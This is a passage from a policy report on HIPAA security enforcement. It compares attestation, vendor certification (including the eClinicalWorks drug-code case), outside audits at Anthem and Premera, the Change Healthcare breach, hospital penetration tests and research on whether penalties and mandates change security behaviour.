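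The six missing risk assessments imply a true rate of missing assessments of roughly 2 to 13 percent. That is far lower than the failure rate in OCR's 2016 desk audits, which found an adequate risk analysis at only 14 percent of covered entities. OCR also audited health plans and pharmacies, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. The gap probably arose because the two reviews used different tests. The Inspector General counted professionals who couldn't produce a document, while OCR's auditors read the documents and judged their quality. A provider could therefore attest, pass an audit and keep its incentive payment with a risk analysis that OCR would have rated 3 or 4.

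The HHS Office of Inspector General's other reviews of the program had different purposes. *The District of Columbia Made Correct Medicaid Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* reviewed payments to five hospitals and one professional and concluded that the hospitals had received the right amounts. *Security of Certified Electronic Health Record Technology Under Meaningful Use* announced audits of whether providers that had received the payments adequately protected their records. Such an audit would have come closest to examining what the attestation was supposed to secure.

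### Whether attesting hospitals had fewer breaches

Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, studied whether hospitals that attested to the first stage later had fewer data breaches. They used propensity score matching, which estimates how likely each hospital was to attest from its characteristics, then compares attesting hospitals with similar ones that did not attest. Matching was needed because attesting hospitals may have been larger or better run to begin with, which would make a comparison with all other hospitals misleading. The study combined matching with difference-in-differences, the method used in the two conflicting studies of breach notification laws.

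The effect varied with the type of breach and the time since attestation.

| Type of breach | Soon after attesting | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External | Fewer | No further improvement in the following year |
| Accidental, by insiders | More | Fewer |
| Malicious, by insiders | No link | No link |

The early drop in external breaches suggests that some hospitals fixed weaknesses as they prepared to attest. The improvement then stalled, which would fit a one-time cleanup, though the hospitals may also have been running out of easy repairs. A risk analysis alone does little to stop malicious insiders, such as an employee who sells patient records.

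The rise in accidental breaches may have occurred because staff made more mistakes while learning new software, or because hospitals became better at noticing mistakes. Kim and Kwon (2019), in *How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches*, lend some support to the first explanation. They found that hospitals pursuing meaningful use, whether or not they had attested, had 1.8 times the risk of an accidental breach but no significant change in breaches overall. Adopting electronic records was associated with about three times the risk of a breach, mostly because of accidents. Breaches were rare in their data, at most 96 a year among thousands of hospitals, so the exact multiples are uncertain.

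Matching can adjust only for differences that researchers can measure. A hospital with an unusually capable security chief might both attest early and suffer fewer attacks. Attestation also came with new software, new routines and a large payment, so the 2018 results can't isolate the effect of the risk analysis.

Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, used data from 243 hospitals and found that compliance had no effect on actual security in organizations with mature security operations. Together, the studies support a modest benefit from the program as a whole, but they don't show that a hospital's signed "yes" is good evidence that its controls operate.

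### Coffey Health System

Coffey Health System runs a 25-bed hospital in Burlington, Kansas. It attested that it had done risk analyses for 2012 and 2013 and collected $2.2 million in incentives. In 2016 two former executives, Bashar Awad and Cynthia McKerrigan, sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over false claims for federal money and share in any money recovered.

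The U.S. Department of Justice's *Kansas Hospital Agrees to Pay $250,000 To Settle False Claims Act Allegations* (May 2019) alleged that Coffey had falsely attested that it conducted or reviewed risk analyses "in accordance with requirements". That wording would cover a hospital that had done no analysis or one that had done a poor analysis, and the settlement did not establish which had happened because no court determined liability. Coffey denied wrongdoing and said it had settled to avoid further legal fees and "the risk of an unfavorable outcome", according to the trade publication HealthLeaders.

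Coffey paid about 11 percent of what it had received, based on the total in Fierce Healthcare's *Coffey Health's $250K settlement highlights meaningful use documentation risks* (2019). A failed audit would have cost it the whole incentive for the audited year. The settlement was presumably cheaper because the government would have had to prove its case in court, whereas in an audit the hospital had to prove that it had met the program's requirements.

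The whistleblowers received about $50,000. They were senior enough to know the facts behind the attestation, which a desk auditor could not easily have learned.

A patient's position is much weaker, as a case against Kettering Health System in Ohio shows. Vicki Sheldon received two letters from Kettering about breaches and sued on the theory that its attestation must have been false. *EHR security breach does not constitute false Meaningful Use attestation* (FierceEMR, 2016) reported that the Sixth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal of her suit in 2016. Individual breaches do not by themselves make an attestation false. The ruling makes sense, because a hospital can analyze its risks properly and still suffer a breach. But it means that someone who sees a control fail usually can't challenge the attestation without inside knowledge of how the provider reached it.

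### eClinicalWorks and the 16 drug codes

Providers could collect incentive payments only if they used certified software. To get a product certified, a vendor had to attest that it met HHS's criteria and then pass testing by an accredited independent body. This seems stronger than a doctor's attestation because someone outside the company ran the product.

eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors of electronic records software, had its product certified this way. One criterion concerned standardized drug codes, which let different systems refer to the same medicine. The product was supposed to be able to retrieve any code from a complete database. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the company instead typed the 16 codes that the test required directly into the software. The product passed.

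The government also alleged that the software did not accurately record users' actions in its audit log and, in some situations, did not reliably record orders for diagnostic images or check for dangerous drug interactions. It alleged that the software failed requirements meant to let a provider move its data to a competitor's system. Doctors who attested that they used certified software may have believed they did, but the government argued that eClinicalWorks had caused them to submit false claims.

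In 2017 the company and its three founders agreed to pay $154.92 million. A developer and two project managers paid smaller sums. The settlement also resolved allegations that the company had paid customers kickbacks to promote its product. As with Coffey, these were allegations, and no court determined liability.

The case again began with a whistleblower. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, received about $30 million. This was about 19 percent of the recovery, close to the 20 percent that the Coffey executives received. Because the reward is proportional to the recovery, people have much more reason to expose a national vendor than a two-doctor clinic, although clinics made most of the attestations.

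### Why a known test measures so little

In RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks $155 Million Settlement*, health technology consultant Stanley Nachimson compared the case to that of Volkswagen, which had programmed diesel cars to run cleanly when they detected an official emissions test. The comparison is close, but by the government's account the drug code trick was simpler. The software didn't need to detect a test, because the company knew which codes the test would use.

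A test of 16 codes is useful only as evidence about how the product handles the thousands of others. That inference holds if the vendor builds its product without knowing which codes the tester will pick. If the vendor knows, it can prepare only those 16, and a pass then shows only that the product handles them.

Drawing the codes at random on the day of the test would almost certainly have exposed this on the first code, because the software recognized only 16 out of thousands. But random draws are worse at finding small gaps. A product that handled 90 percent of all codes would pass a random test of 16 about 19 percent of the time, and one that handled 99 percent would pass about 85 percent of the time. Because looking up a code is mechanical, the tester could avoid this problem by having a computer try every code.

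Vendors need to know what they must build, but a certifying body can publish the requirement, the method and the pass mark while keeping the test items secret. Vendors would still know that their software must retrieve any code in the database.

Fresh test items would not have caught everything, because an interaction check that fails only in certain situations can pass many ordinary trials. The faulty audit log is probably the most serious defect for verification, because a hospital reviews that log to learn who opened which records. If the log is wrong, the hospital may review it every week and still miss a snooping employee, and an investigator who later asks for the log will receive bad evidence.

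Certification also took place before most doctors had used the product, so it provided little evidence of how the software would behave in a busy clinic over a year. The settlement partly addressed this through a five-year agreement with the Inspector General. eClinicalWorks had to hire an outside organization to assess its software quality controls and report to the Inspector General twice a year. It also had to tell customers promptly about safety problems, list them all online, and let customers transfer their data to another vendor without penalty.

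## Outside technical testing at Anthem and Premera, and the Change Healthcare breach

Some health insurers cover federal employees and so, unlike eClinicalWorks, face outside tests of systems already in daily use. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) contracts with these insurers, and its Office of Inspector General (OPM OIG) audits the computers that process federal employees' claims. The auditors read policies and interview staff, but unlike OCR's desk auditors they also ask to run scanning software on a sample of the insurer's servers. They visited Anthem in early 2013 and Premera Blue Cross a year later. Both announced very large breaches in early 2015.

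### Anthem refuses the scan

OPM OIG's auditors asked to run their usual test at Anthem, which was then called WellPoint. In this test, a program records the actual security settings on each server in a sample, and the auditors compare them with the settings the company has approved. If the two generally match, the auditors gain some confidence in the servers they didn't check. According to OPM OIG's *Audit of Information Systems General and Application Controls at WellPoint Inc* (2013), WellPoint refused the test, citing a corporate policy against letting outsiders connect to its network.

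The auditors then asked whether WellPoint checked its own settings. Staff described what appeared to be a thorough program, but when the auditors asked for supporting documents, WellPoint couldn't produce any evidence that the program had ever existed. The auditors recorded a formal limitation on their work and wrote that they could not attest that the servers were securely configured.

The auditors called WellPoint's vulnerability scanning program mature and found that it covered the vast majority of devices. But it skipped several servers that held federal data, and the auditors found no evidence that anyone had ever scanned them. WellPoint replied that these were desktop machines without federal data, which it would retire within 60 days. The auditors answered, correctly, that an attacker could use any unscanned machine to enter the network and reach the data from there.

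Some of WellPoint's controls were weak by design. Its policy allowed 90 days to fix a serious known flaw on internet-facing servers and 180 days on internal ones. The company logged its system administrators' actions but reviewed the logs only after someone reported a problem. It promised to have automated monitoring running by the end of 2013 and fully checked by September 30, 2014.

In January 2015, Anthem discovered a breach that exposed data on 78.8 million people. The company later told the *Financial Times* that it had addressed the vast majority of the 2013 recommendations, according to CIAB's *2013 report highlighted Anthem weaknesses*. Healthcare Dive reported that OPM OIG asked to return that summer to run only the tests WellPoint had blocked, and that Anthem refused again.

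Anthem's stated reason was that giving auditors access would violate its security policies. An insurer has reason to be cautious, since a scan can disrupt a busy server and any outside connection could let an attacker in. But according to HIPAA Journal, a lawyer for the inspector general told reporters that the office had run the same scans at numerous other insurers without incident. Anthem's own staff could also have run the tools alongside the auditors, as Premera's did.

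The scan might not have prevented the breach. It would have covered only a sample of servers, nearly two years before Anthem found the intruders, and Anthem might have acted on the results as slowly as Premera did.

### Premera's 17 days

Premera cooperated fully, and the auditors praised its staff for being open to suggestions. The scans found that Premera had not always installed critical security patches on time, that several servers ran unsupported software with known weaknesses, and that several had settings that could let an intruder with limited access gain much wider control. OPM OIG's *Audit of Information Systems General and Application Controls at Premera Blue Cross* (2014) made ten recommendations. The dates of the intrusion come from Fierce Healthcare's *Premera knew systems were vulnerable prior to attack*.

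| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January–February 2014 | Auditors work on site at Premera |
| April 18, 2014 | Premera receives the draft report |
| May 5, 2014 | Intruders enter its systems |
| June 30, 2014 | Premera's reply promises most of the server repairs by December 31 |
| November 28, 2014 | OPM OIG issues the final report |
| January 29, 2015 | Premera discovers the intrusion, which affects 11 million people |

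A company can't easily repair its servers in 17 days, and Healthcare Dive concluded that the warning probably came too late to prevent the attack. But Premera likely knew earlier, because the auditors had given it a list of specific technical weaknesses during the audit, before they wrote the draft report. It may have had the scan results several weeks longer than the report dates suggest.

The intruders also stayed for almost nine months. Premera sent its reply to the auditors eight weeks after the intruders had entered, and the auditors issued their final report while they were still inside. By June, Premera had installed a keypad at its data center door, as the auditors had advised, but it gave itself until the end of the year to fix the servers. Some delay was reasonable, because a server patch can break the software that pays claims and a keypad is quicker to install, but eight months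 was a long time for weaknesses of this kind. A Premera spokesman described the audit as routine in SC Magazine's *Premera warned to fix security holes shortly before being breached*.

Premera also disputed the finding on patches. It had given the auditors a copy of its patching policy and maintained that it was installing critical patches in line with it. The auditors replied that their scans had shown Premera missing the policy's deadlines. A reviewer with only the policy could not have checked Premera's claim.

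The auditors applied the same reasoning to disaster recovery. Premera sent a document to show that it tested whether it could restore its less important systems after a disaster. The auditors agreed that the document explained how to do the tests but would not accept it as evidence that anyone had done them.

### What the same auditors concluded about HIPAA

Both audit reports end with a short section on HIPAA, for which the auditors relied on the insurers' policies, yearly policy reviews and staff training. In each report, they wrote that nothing had come to their attention to suggest the insurer was breaking HIPAA rules.

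OCR later alleged that both Anthem and Premera had failed to do a proper risk analysis across the whole enterprise. Anthem paid $16 million in 2018, a record for OCR, and Premera paid $6.85 million in 2020. Neither admitted liability. The auditors, however, had written in 2014 that Premera routinely assessed its risks across the enterprise.

OCR had hindsight, and it probably held risk analyses to a higher standard than OPM's auditors did, as it had in its own desk audits. But the contrast within the Premera report doesn't depend on hindsight, because the same auditors, within the same few months, found no HIPAA problem when they read the policies and found missing patches when they scanned the servers. Unpatched servers are clearly relevant to HIPAA's requirement that organizations protect patient data against reasonably anticipated threats.

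### The portal at Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare processes insurance claims and payments for hospitals, doctors and pharmacies across the country. UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the largest US health insurer, bought the company in October 2022, and criminals shut Change Healthcare down sixteen months later.

Andrew Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive, said in written testimony to the Senate Finance Committee that attackers used stolen login details on February 12, 2024, to enter a Change portal for remote access to staff desktop computers. The portal did not have multi-factor authentication, so a username and password were enough. The attackers then moved into other systems, copied data, and launched ransomware nine days after entering. UnitedHealth disconnected Change from the rest of its network, and Witty told senators that he had ordered the payment of a $22 million ransom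 (Southwick, 2024).

Multi-factor login was already a company-wide requirement. Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) quotes Witty's testimony that Change "unfortunately and frustratingly" lacked it on this portal. Experts at Change had published articles two years earlier urging health care companies to take such measures. This part of Witty's account is credible because he was admitting a failure that a chief executive has reason to play down.

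OCR's report to Congress puts the number of people affected at 192 million, more than half the population of the United States. Senator Ron Wyden said at the hearing that "cybersecurity 101" could have stopped the attack, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He is probably right about how the attackers got in. Attackers can get around multi-factor login, for instance by persuading an employee to approve a login that isn't theirs, but if it had been in place, a stolen password alone would not have been enough.

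OCR opened an investigation in March 2024 and appears to have announced no settlement or penalty by late 2026. That isn't unusual, since its recent ransomware settlements took a median of 4.5 years. At that pace, this case would end around the start of 2029. *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years* (Hughes, 2026) reports that two groups of shareholders sued UnitedHealth in August 2026, alleging that it had ignored the security lapses that led to the attack. No court has ruled on the claim.

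UnitedHealth's failure was harder to find than M.D. Anderson's, because multi-factor login may have been working almost everywhere else. If only one of 500 remote-access portals lacked it, an auditor who checked 25 at random would have had a 5 percent chance of picking that portal.

Newly acquired businesses are an obvious place to look for such exceptions. Attackers also reached Providence Medical Institute and Lehigh Valley through practices those organizations had acquired. A buyer's policy can apply from the day the sale closes, but someone still has to find the acquired company's systems and change the settings on each one.

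### Simulated attacks on three hospitals

The HHS Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) has gone beyond scanning by paying specialists to attack hospitals with their consent. It announced tests at ten hospitals on its project page, *Audits of the Effectiveness of HHS's Governance To Ensure Hospitals Implement Measures*. It began the project in 2021 and had published results for three hospitals by mid-2026, without naming them.

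| Hospital | When tested | What the testers attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, Northeast | May 2022 | 26 systems reachable from the internet, including 13 web applications | Logged in to one system by guessing passwords; found weaknesses in all 13 applications |
| Large, Southeast | August–September 2022 | 4 web applications | Logged in to one with a stolen password; found a flaw in another |
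| Small, Southeast | Not stated; report finished in June 2026 | Not stated | The hospital detected the testers; no recommendations |

At the Northeastern hospital, the testers combined two minor faults. One system let anyone on the internet view a list of valid usernames, and another accepted weak passwords, so the testers tried common passwords with the listed names until one worked. Hospital policy required a security review before any new system was connected, but for these two the hospital had relied on its vendor's recommended settings, which left out the controls that would have stopped the testers. HHS OIG's *A Large Northeastern Hospital Could Improve Certain Security Controls* (2025) reports that the systems were for project management and, according to the hospital, held no patient data. An attacker could still have used them as a starting point to reach systems that did.

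The Southeastern test resembles the Change Healthcare attack on a small scale. The testers sent 2,171 phishing emails linking to a fake website that asked for a password. The hospital blocked the last 500. Of the 1,671 that arrived, 108 led someone to click, and one person entered a username and password. HHS OIG's *A Large Southeastern Hospital Could Improve Certain Security Controls* (2026) treats this as a good result for the staff and makes no recommendation about it. But one password was enough to open the page where employees manage their accounts, and there a user could turn multi-factor login on or off and add or remove devices. The testers had agreed not to change any settings. A real attacker might still have needed approval from a manager or another device, but HHS OIG thought a skilled one could trick someone into giving it.

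The other flaw at this hospital came from a vendor's software update and could have let an attacker feed harmful commands to a web application. The hospital's own vulnerability scans and penetration tests by outside firms had both missed it, but HHS OIG's contractor found it. Different testers find different things, so a clean result from one of them is only moderate evidence that a system is safe.

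HHS OIG has tested other health systems in the same way. Its report *The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network IT System's Cybersecurity Controls* identified 22 vulnerabilities, mostly related to network monitoring, in the national computer system that matches donated organs with patients. The vulnerabilities existed because required controls were missing or weren't operating effectively. *Summary Report of Prior Office of Inspector General Penetration Tests* found that ten states detected some simulated attacks on their Medicaid systems and missed others.

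Three hospitals are too few to show how secure hospitals are in general, and the reports give no sign that HHS OIG picked them at random. The testers spent a few weeks attacking mostly internet-facing systems, within limits that each hospital had agreed to in writing. Within those limits, the results were fairly encouraging. Each hospital stopped most of the attacks, and the one that performed best was small. This is some evidence that a hospital doesn't have to be rich to defend itself, though one hospital can't prove it.

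### What each examination could have seen

Documents, scans and simulated attacks each provide a different kind of evidence about a control. A continuous check provides a fourth kind by comparing, every day, a list of the systems that should have the control with a list of the systems where it is actually running. Any system only on the first list is a gap, and the records show how long each gap lasted. WellPoint had described a similar check for server settings to its auditors.

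| Examination | Premera's late patches | Change's unprotected portal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | No, because Premera had a patching policy | No, because company policy required multi-factor login | Whether anyone followed the policy on every system |
| Vulnerability scan | Yes, on the servers in the sample | Only if the scan reached the portal and checked how it handled logins | Stolen passwords, servers outside the sample, and weaknesses that appear later |
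| Simulated attack | Possibly, if the testers got inside and needed an unpatched server | Probably, if the portal was within the agreed limits | Anything the testers didn't try |
| Continuous check | Yes, on every listed server | Yes, if the list included Change's systems | Systems nobody listed, and controls that run but don't work well |

For Change Healthcare, the continuous check would have been the best of the four. The missing control was easy to detect, since a login page either asks for a second proof of identity or doesn't, and a computer can check thousands of pages a night. The hard part is compiling a complete list of pages to check. UnitedHealth's list would have needed to include the portals of a company it had recently bought, and WellPoint's scanning program shows that even a well-run inventory can omit a few machines. One remedy is for someone outside the company to search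 the internet for login pages that appear to belong to it and compare them with the company's list.

Under the 2025 proposal to require scans every six months, a portal set up the day after a scan could stay exposed until the next one, whereas a daily check would report it the next morning.

A continuous check is much weaker for controls that need judgment. It could confirm that WellPoint's servers were recording what administrators did, but not that a person reading the logs would recognize an intruder. Only a real or simulated attack can test that. At the small Southeastern hospital, the staff or their systems noticed a simulated attack as it happened.

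The four also differ in whom an outsider has to trust. The company normally runs a continuous check itself, so an inspector would need to confirm that the lists are complete and that nobody edited the results. OPM's auditors and HHS OIG's testers saw the systems directly, but only on the days and machines the insurers and hospitals allowed.

### From a finding to a repair

Premera's scan found real weaknesses, and the auditors reported them in writing before the breach. But the scan didn't make Premera repair them quickly, and it couldn't have revealed the intruders, because a vulnerability scan checks for weaknesses an attacker could use, not for attackers who are already inside.

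Repairs also might not have kept the intruders out. When OCR settled with Premera, it described a phishing email that had installed malicious software. Patches don't stop an employee from opening an email, but they can stop what comes next, and so could correcting the settings that let an intruder gain wider control. No public account establishes whether the Premera intruders used any of the weaknesses the auditors listed.

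The auditors' procedure made delay easy. They recommended that Premera send OPM evidence of each repair as part of a later "audit resolution process", and they let Premera set its own deadline of December 31. They had already seen at Premera that a document can describe a test nobody has run. Running the same scan again a month later was the obvious way to confirm the patches, but the final report doesn't mention a second scan.

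HHS OIG's hospital tests show that the worst findings can be fixed more quickly. When the testers told the Northeastern hospital that they had logged in, it said it had cut off remote access to both systems and changed the compromised passwords. The Southeastern hospital said it fixed the flaw in its web application after the testers reported it. Showing a hospital that a stranger can get in may persuade it to act faster than giving it a list of missing patches, though these hospitals also had less to repair than Premera.

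The rest of the process was slow. HHS OIG published its reports on the Northeastern and Southeastern hospitals 38 and about 40 months after the respective tests. During that time, other hospitals could have had the same weaknesses without learning from either case. By mid-2026, HHS OIG still listed as open all five of its recommendations to the Northeastern hospital and all four to the Southeastern one. It wrote in both reports that it had not yet confirmed the changes the hospitals described.

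For the organ transplant system, HHS OIG went further, recommending that the federal agency in charge require its contractor to fix all 22 vulnerabilities and then verify that the contractor had done so.

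## Which mechanisms changed behavior

HHS's testers could cite repairs at individual hospitals, but nobody has checked whether the hospitals they tested became safer than those they did not test. Most of the record lacks this kind of comparison. The table compares the eight mechanisms by what each one examined, how likely an organization was to face it, and how strong the evidence is that it changed behavior.

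| Mechanism | What it examined | Who examined it | Chance of examination | What followed from failure | Evidence of changed behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal desk audits | Paper, plus a few dated cases | OCR and a contractor | About 1 in 17,600 a year | A poor rating, and three follow-up reviews | Not measured |
| Penalties (M.D. Anderson) | The state of lost devices, and paper | OCR, HHS's judges, a court | Near certain after a large breach | A fine in a few cases; the court threw this one out | Not measured |
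| Recognized security practices | Mostly paper, about 12 months of operation | OCR | Only for organizations already under investigation | No discount | Not measured |
| Settlements and corrective action plans | Paper | OCR | Near certain after a large breach | In about one review in 61, a payment, usually with monitoring | Not measured |
| Right of access | Outcome: whether the records arrived | The patient, then OCR | Every request | Advice, then a payment if the patient complained again | Measured but confounded |
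| Breach notification | Outcome, and the state of a device on the day it went missing | The organization itself | Every breach it detects | Letters, public listing, investigation, lawsuits | Measured for encryption purchases, not for fewer breaches |
| Attestation and certification | Paper, and software on a known test | The provider, a contractor, a testing body | About 3 percent of professionals over three years | Repayment of a year's incentive | Measured but confounded |
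| Outside technical testing | The state of systems on a few dates | Two inspectors general | Ten hospitals, and insurers of federal workers | Recommendations | Single repairs, no comparison |

Very little of this examined whether controls operated over time. OCR's standard for recognized practices includes operation over time, but OCR judged it mostly from documents. Azul Vision must file lists of records requests covering two years of operation, but that is only one company.

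An organization that reports a breach is almost certain to be examined, but it is less likely to pay a settlement or penalty. LaMaster and Connelly (2026), in *Ransomware enforcement update*, counted 19 completed ransomware investigations by April 2026, while organizations had reported 222 ransomware breaches in 2021 alone.

### Measured, confounded and unmeasured change

The evidence is strongest for the encryption exemption, because differences between state laws gave researchers a comparison group. That evidence shows that more hospitals adopted encryption software, but not how many laptops they encrypted.

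The improvements measured for the right of access and for attestation both have several possible causes, such as providers' familiarity with the company sending the requests and hospitals' new software. HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare Data Breach Statistics* (2026) likewise attributes the fall in theft and loss to several changes.

For the other five mechanisms there is no measurement at all, though some of them may have led to repairs that nobody counted.

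### Whether liability made vendors safer

Business associates became directly liable under HIPAA in September 2013, and two rigorous-looking studies reached opposite conclusions about the effect. One is by Yaraghi and Gopal, whose *Profiles in patient privacy protection* (2018) estimated that the change prevented 165 vendor breaches by January 2017. Their journal article, *The Role of HIPAA Omnibus Rules*, used data to August 2017 and estimated 180.

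The control group was covered entities, because HIPAA had bound them all along. Providers' breach reports rose from 13.27 to 22.57 a month after the deadline, while vendors' reports went from 3.57 to 2.84, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. About 93 percent of the estimated effect comes from the rise in providers' reports. The estimate holds only if vendors' reports would also have risen sharply without the rule. At 2.84 a month, vendors reported about 114 breaches in the 40 months after the deadline, so 165 prevented breaches would mean the rule had cut the total by more than half.

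Ignatovski found no such drop. Vendors were involved in 22.1 percent of large breaches before the rule and 20.9 percent from 2014 to 2019, and counting the transition year in either period made no real difference.

The two studies probably disagree because they counted vendor breaches differently. Yaraghi and Gopal appear to have counted a breach as a vendor's only when the vendor filed the report, and found 279 among 1,819. Ignatovski also counted breaches that a hospital reported and marked as involving a vendor, and his yearly figures through 2016 add up to 395 out of 1,823. Together, the figures suggest that vendors filed most vendor-related reports themselves before the deadline and little more than half afterward. If so, much of the apparent improvement was a change in who filed the reports.

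Ignatovski's measure is the better one for this question, but it isn't conclusive, because vendors were handling more patient data every year and a flat share might hide some improvement. He also suggests that liability alone might do little because OCR has brought few cases against vendors, given how many there are.

### The expected cost of an audit

In 2016, a hospital lawyer might reasonably have wondered whether OCR's audits were worth worrying about. HHS's *Supporting Statement for HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rules* estimates that HIPAA applies to 1,822,600 organizations, a million of them business associates. The payments in the four ransomware settlements of April 2026 are typical.

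| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Audits per year (207 over two years) | 103.5 |
| Chance of an audit in a given year | 1 in 17,610 |
| Average payment, April 2026 | $291,250 |
| Expected cost per year, if every audit led to a payment | $16.54 |
| Yearly cost of documenting a risk analysis (10 hours at $119.94) | $1,199 |

On these numbers, the control costs about 72 times as much as the penalty it avoids. Encryption is cheaper. Kwon and Johnson, who studied hospital security spending, priced it at $24 per user for three years, or $8 a year, so $16.54 would cover about two users for a year.

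Assuming that every audit led to a payment greatly overstates the expected cost. Three of the 207 audits led to a compliance review, and about one review in 61 led to a payment in 2024. Including both steps lowers the expected cost to less than half a cent. The calculation also spreads the audits over only 2016 and 2017, leaving out the roughly seven years that followed, when OCR did no audits.

Other assumptions matter less. The count of organizations is newer than the audits. HHS once estimated that there were one to two million business associates and used the low end, so the true chance may be smaller. Payments also vary widely. *From $5,000 to $800,000, Days Apart, OCR Security Settlements Show Puzzling Math* (2025) reports a total of about $7.6 million over 15 actions in the first five months of 2025. That is an average of roughly $507,000, which raises the $16.54 to about $29.

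OCR selected hospitals for audit far more often than small practices, so the average understates the risk for hospitals. It audited 25 hospitals. If there are about 5,000 in total, the number that collected incentive payments, each had roughly a 1 in 400 chance of being audited in a given year, which raises the expected cost to $728. A hospital's risk analysis also takes far more than the ten hours HHS gives as an average across organizations of all sizes.

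OCR would have needed about 7,500 audits a year, each followed by a payment, to make the $1,199 worth spending through audits alone.

The figure leaves out nearly all the other reasons organizations have to protect data. Lehigh Valley's patients won $65 million, about 80 times what OCR collected. State attorneys general bring their own cases, and corrective action plans take staff time. A breached hospital may also have to win patients back. *Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures* (2018) found that a breach was associated with 64 percent higher yearly spending on advertising. Publicity may also spread the effect of a settlement beyond the organization that pays. Security Boulevard's *Health Entities and Ransomware* (2026) calls the settlements OCR's "common law" because lawyers read them to learn what OCR expects.

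But most of these costs follow a breach, so they give a hospital good reason to avoid losing data but much less reason to prove that its controls work.

### Spending before a breach and spending under a mandate

If penalties are such a small part of the motive, it matters whether security spending that regulators force works as well as spending that hospitals choose. Kwon and Johnson (2014) addressed this question in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*. They estimated how investments a hospital made before any breach (proactive) and those it made in response to one (reactive) each affected the rate of later security failures. Their sample was 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to Johnson (2013), in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*.

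An appendix to the study repeats the analysis with each hospital's controls measured in dollars. The numbers below are hazard ratios. A ratio of 0.960 means that each additional unit of spending is associated with a 4 percent lower failure rate, and a ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Factor | Hazard ratio | Distinguishable from 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive spending, per unit | 0.960 | Yes |
| Reactive spending, per unit | 0.998 | No |
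| Being subject to a legal mandate | 0.212 | Yes |
| Extra factor on proactive spending under a mandate | 1.032 | Yes |

Under a mandate, the benefit of a unit of proactive spending shrinks from 4 percent to about 1 percent (a combined ratio of 0.960 × 1.032, or 0.991). Kwon and Johnson concluded that voluntary investments have more impact than involuntary ones. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a student's account of the study, plausibly suggests that an organization under a mandate may work toward the mandate instead of analyzing its own threats. OCR's auditors saw something like this in 2016, when organizations sent them template manuals they had not adapted.

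Hospitals subject to a mandate had much lower failure rates to begin with (third row of the table), so the finding above is a weak argument against mandates. The advantage fades as proactive spending grows, so a mandate seems to help most where a hospital would otherwise spend little. A 79 percent reduction is too large to credit entirely to a law, since places with and without one differ in other ways. Still, the direction of the estimate is evidence against the view that compelled security is useless.

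Hospitals that invest early are probably also better managed. Kwon and Johnson correct for this statistically, but the correction is only as good as its model of which hospitals invest early. The data run from 2005 to 2009, mostly before OCR could enforce the Security Rule, so they are better evidence about mandates in general than about OCR.

In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) followed more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. Hospitals with more security technologies had more breaches on average, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They then used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over time. The risk stayed roughly flat after 2006 in one group, while in the other, more technology went with a rising risk. They called the second group symbolic adopters, meaning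 hospitals that adopt a practice for appearances without working it into daily routines. Smaller, older and for-profit hospitals were more likely to be in this group.

Concentra's laptops and the attestation program fit the description of symbolic adoption. But nobody inspected the hospitals to see whether theirs was symbolic. The model grouped hospitals by their breach records, so "symbolic" is an interpretation of why some did worse. Those hospitals might instead have been poorer or had worse luck with attackers.

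### How much stricter sanctions deter

*Fool Me Twice?* (Buckman, Hashim and colleagues, 2019) compared how provisions of state notification laws affected repeat breaches at companies in all industries from 2005 to 2016. It found that provisions making a breach more expensive cut repeat breaches by up to 50 percent, depending on the provision.

Their reasoning starts from a simple model of a company's profit:

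profit = K − P(effort) × cost − effort

K is a constant, P(effort) is the chance of a breach, which falls as the company puts in more effort, and cost is what the company loses in a breach. The company adds effort until spending one more dollar reduces its expected losses by exactly one dollar. If the cost of a breach goes up, the company spends more.

Under the same model, OCR's payments probably deter so little because they add little to what a breach already costs. A payment of $291,250 in one review out of 61 adds about $4,800 to the average cost of a large breach. Buckman and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 million for a first breach and nearly $10 million for a later one, so OCR adds about a tenth of one percent to the cost of a first breach. Those estimates cover all industries, but even if health care breaches cost a tenth as much, OCR would add only about 1 percent.

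The study behind the 50 percent figure includes only companies that had already had a breach, so it can't show whether strict laws prevent first breaches. It also assigns each company the law of the state where the breach happened, although notification requirements depend on where the customers live. Kesari later studied identity theft instead and found that letting consumers sue had only a small effect on it.

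Buckman and colleagues also classed the encryption exemption as a weaker sanction because it spares some companies the cost of notifying. The exemption does weaken deterrence in general, but it applies only to companies whose data was encrypted, so it gives other companies a reason to encrypt. That may be why hospitals bought more encryption.

### Whether visible duties explain the pattern

Another possible explanation for most of this is that organizations do what other people can see and neglect the rest, whatever the enforcement method. Patients can see breach letters and late records, but not an internal risk analysis.

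The desk audits allow a rough test because one enforcer examined several duties at the same time and attached almost no consequences to any of them. Most organizations did well on posting their privacy notice online and sending breach letters on time, and few did well on risk analysis or risk management. These results fit the rival explanation, that organizations perform the duties outsiders can see. The results for access to records don't fit it, because only 11 percent did well there, even though patients can easily tell when their records don't arrive. Some of that low score reflects missing logs. Cost also complicates the comparison, since posting a notice is much cheaper than managing risk.

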